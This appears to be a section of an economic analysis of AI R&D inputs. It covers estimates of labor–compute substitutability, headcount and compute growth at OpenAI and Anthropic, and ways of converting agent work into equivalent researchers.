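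Research computing power was the hardest input to measure. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every lab and year. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes most of OpenAI's 2024 R&D computing to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, only the constant in the equation would change, but if the true ratio changed over time, the estimate of *σ* could be biased.

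The first specification uses computing power directly and gives a *σ* of 2.58, which makes labor and computing power strong substitutes. The second replaces computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, or research computing power divided by the amount needed to train a leading model, and gives a *σ* of −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative *σ*, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

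The specifications give opposite results because they count different things as an input. One counts units of computing, which have become much cheaper relative to wages, and the other counts near-frontier experiments, which have become more expensive because the models have grown so much. Labs spent a growing share of their money on computing, which means they were switching to a cheaper input under the first specification, or paying more for one they couldn't do without under the second.

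Neither result is firm. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first specification were right, adding training computing power as a control shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely. The estimate also falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, which is too imprecise to rule out complements, and to 0.89 when computing prices are calculated differently. The second specification's estimate stays near or below zero in these tests, but its fixed ratio of research to training computing keeps the number of experiments constant over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

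#### What errors in headcount would do

Using total headcount biases the estimate if the research share of staff changes, and at OpenAI it has fallen sharply. If wages rise tenfold relative to computing prices and computing power per employee rises 380-fold, *σ* is 2.58. If the research share also falls from 80% to 20%, computing power per researcher rises about 1,520-fold, and *σ* is 3.2. The falling share would therefore make labor and computing power look less substitutable than they are. In the second specification, the control for training computing power would absorb much of a steady decline in the research share.

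Random errors in headcount have a different effect when the wage is calculated as staff costs divided by headcount. A headcount that is too high then makes the wage and computing power per person too low by the same percentage, which pulls the estimate of *σ* toward 1. Such errors would bring the estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 closer together, so they can't explain the large gap between them.

Market-research counts for OpenAI were about twice as high as press counts after 2023. Leaving out 2024 removes most of that discrepancy and barely changes the estimates, which become 2.64 and −0.13. Better headcounts would improve the study, but they probably wouldn't settle which specification is right.

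### Growth rates in forecasts

Some models leave out hiring. Whitfill and Wu study whether AI that replaces researchers could cause explosive progress over a short period, so they hold the number of human researchers fixed. This growth factor of 1.0x is a simplifying assumption and isn't taken from data.

The growth rate matters more when researchers use past progress to estimate the return to research. If algorithm quality and research effort both grow steadily, the production function implies

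$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\, g_F$$

where both growth rates are in log points. The fraction *λ*/(1 − *φ*) is the return to research. If it is above 1 and labor can easily substitute for computing power, AI researchers that improve their own algorithms could make progress faster and faster. This is the kind of return that Cunningham and colleagues estimate.

If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year and labor is the only input, the 2.2x annual growth of OpenAI's total headcount since early 2023 implies a return of 0.69/0.79, or 0.88. Growth of 1.4x, a plausible rate for its research headcount, implies a return of 0.69/0.34, or about 2. This simple model predicts an explosion only if the return is above 1, so its prediction depends on which headcount is used.

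Headcount forecasts are just as sensitive to the data source. Extending the market-research trends from September 2025 gives OpenAI about 26,000 employees in July 2027, and Anthropic and DeepMind about 11,000 each. The press-based trends give 7,400 for OpenAI and 14,000 for Anthropic.

The two forecasts of OpenAI's headcount differ by a factor of 3.5, even though they look less than two years ahead. In Greenblatt's formula, that difference is enough to double the predicted rate of progress. Neither forecast separates researchers from other staff, and the lower one is already below the 8,000 employees OpenAI planned to have by the end of 2026.

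### Staff growth against compute growth

Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That November 2026 analysis, published by Epoch AI, put growth at OpenAI at 3x a year. Dividing by staff growth gives the growth in spending per person:

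| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | 4x | 3x |
| Total headcount since early 2023 | 3.0x | 2.2x |
| Compute spending per employee | 1.3x | 1.4x |
| Research headcount, low to high estimate | 1.9x to 2.5x | 1.2x to 2.0x |
| Compute spending per researcher | 1.6x to 2.1x | 1.5x to 2.5x |

Anthropic's compute spending per employee rose from about $2.5 million in 2023 to about $8.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, assuming its staff grew steadily between counts. That is growth of 1.5x a year, slightly more than the rounded growth rates imply. Anthropic now spends about six times as much on compute as on staff.

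Computing power has grown faster than spending because chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If its staff grew steadily from 770 in November 2023 to 4,500 in March 2026, the number of H100 equivalents per employee rose from about 120 to 460, or 1.9x a year.

OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to run its products, a larger share than in 2024. If the share used for research and training fell from two-thirds to half while its total computing power quadrupled, the amount used for research and training tripled that year.

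Even with growth of 3x a year, computing power would have contributed more than hiring to the growth of OpenAI's research effort. In Greenblatt's formula, research labor growing 1.4x a year and computing power growing 3x raise effort by a factor of 1.4^0.55 × 3^0.45, or about 2x a year. Computing power accounts for almost three-quarters of that growth in log points, and would still account for more than half if research labor grew 2.0x a year.

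Faster hiring therefore has a modest effect on growth in total research effort. If OpenAI's research headcount growth rose from 1.2x to 1.4x a year after ChatGPT's release, growth in its research effort would rise from 1.8x to 2.0x.

### Research work done by agents

Until about 2025, counting people was a reasonable way to measure research labor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed none before that year, though they considered 2024 borderline. For a future in which AI can fully replace a researcher, they define labor as

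$$L = H + \frac{A K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

where *K*_inf is the computing power available to run AI systems and *c* sets how much of it one AI researcher needs. The second term can grow without anyone being hired.

Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the October figure in OpenAI's November report was 5.7 workdays per researcher.

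Agents have also taken over work that people used to do. Several OpenAI teams that helped researchers debug their experiments had fewer people come to their office hours in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This change frees people for other research, but headcount figures don't reflect it.

#### Use at list prices

The median OpenAI researcher used about $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. This matches Emberson's October finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which fitted trend lines that allow the growth rate to change. This pace can't last long, because another year of monthly doubling would bring the median to nearly $10 million a day.

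The dollar value of agent use at list prices is a poor measure of work done. From August to October it rose fourfold for the median researcher, while agent running time per researcher rose only about 1.8x. Switching to a more expensive model raises the dollar figure even if the agents finish no more tasks, and failed attempts add to it too. OpenAI also doesn't pay list prices for its own models.

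The table gives four rough ways to convert agents into added researchers. The price comparison assumes that OpenAI's researchers cost as much as Anthropic's average employee, about $4,800 per working day.

| Evidence | Assumption | Added researchers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time at OpenAI | An agent's hour equals a person's hour | 570 |
| Speed-up at Anthropic | AI caused 80% of it | About 170 |
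| Survey of OpenAI staff | Respondents judged a trade correctly | 67 |
| List-price use at OpenAI | A dollar of AI equals a dollar of staff | 50 |

Running time gives by far the largest number and is the least believable measure. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the August figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Several agents may try the same task, and a person has to check the results.

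In the survey, 101 people said how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, agents multiply each person's output by 1.67, which is equivalent to adding 67 researchers to a team of 100. This estimate rests on answers to a hypothetical question, not on the measured output of smaller teams.

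The Anthropic estimate starts from measured progress. METR, a group that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining performance data and staffing records and interviewing about 15 employees. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

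If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, a lab would need 2.7 times as many researchers to achieve that without more computing power. Tadepalli argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, because Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand R&D computing as its researchers became more productive. That would lower the estimate to less than twice as many researchers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement.

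Estimated growth in research labor depends on which conversion is used. If research headcount grew 1.4x in a year and agents added no research labor at the start of that year, total research labor would have grown 2.3x (1.4 × 1.67) using the survey figure and 9.4x using the running-time figure.

#### Tasks that agents can and can't do

In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

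Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

Agents are weaker at deciding what to work on and judging what they find. Very little of their output at OpenAI was high-level planning, and researchers interviewed for the November report criticized their research judgment. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

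In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and found similar weaknesses. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

Work that only people can do limits how much agents add. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli derives the most research a lab can do with unlimited AI labor when AI can handle only a share *α* of the tasks:

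$$\overline{R} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here *L* is human labor alone, and *σ* measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. *σ* must be below 1 for the formula to apply. With *σ* at 0.5, a lab whose agents can do half the tasks can do at most four times as much as its people could alone. If the agents can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 100 times.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's own index, which relies partly on Claude's ratings. If agents could do those tasks and no others without supervision, the limit would be 1.8 times. For any given *α*, the limit is proportional to the number of people, so a lab that doubles its research staff also doubles the most it can achieve with agents.
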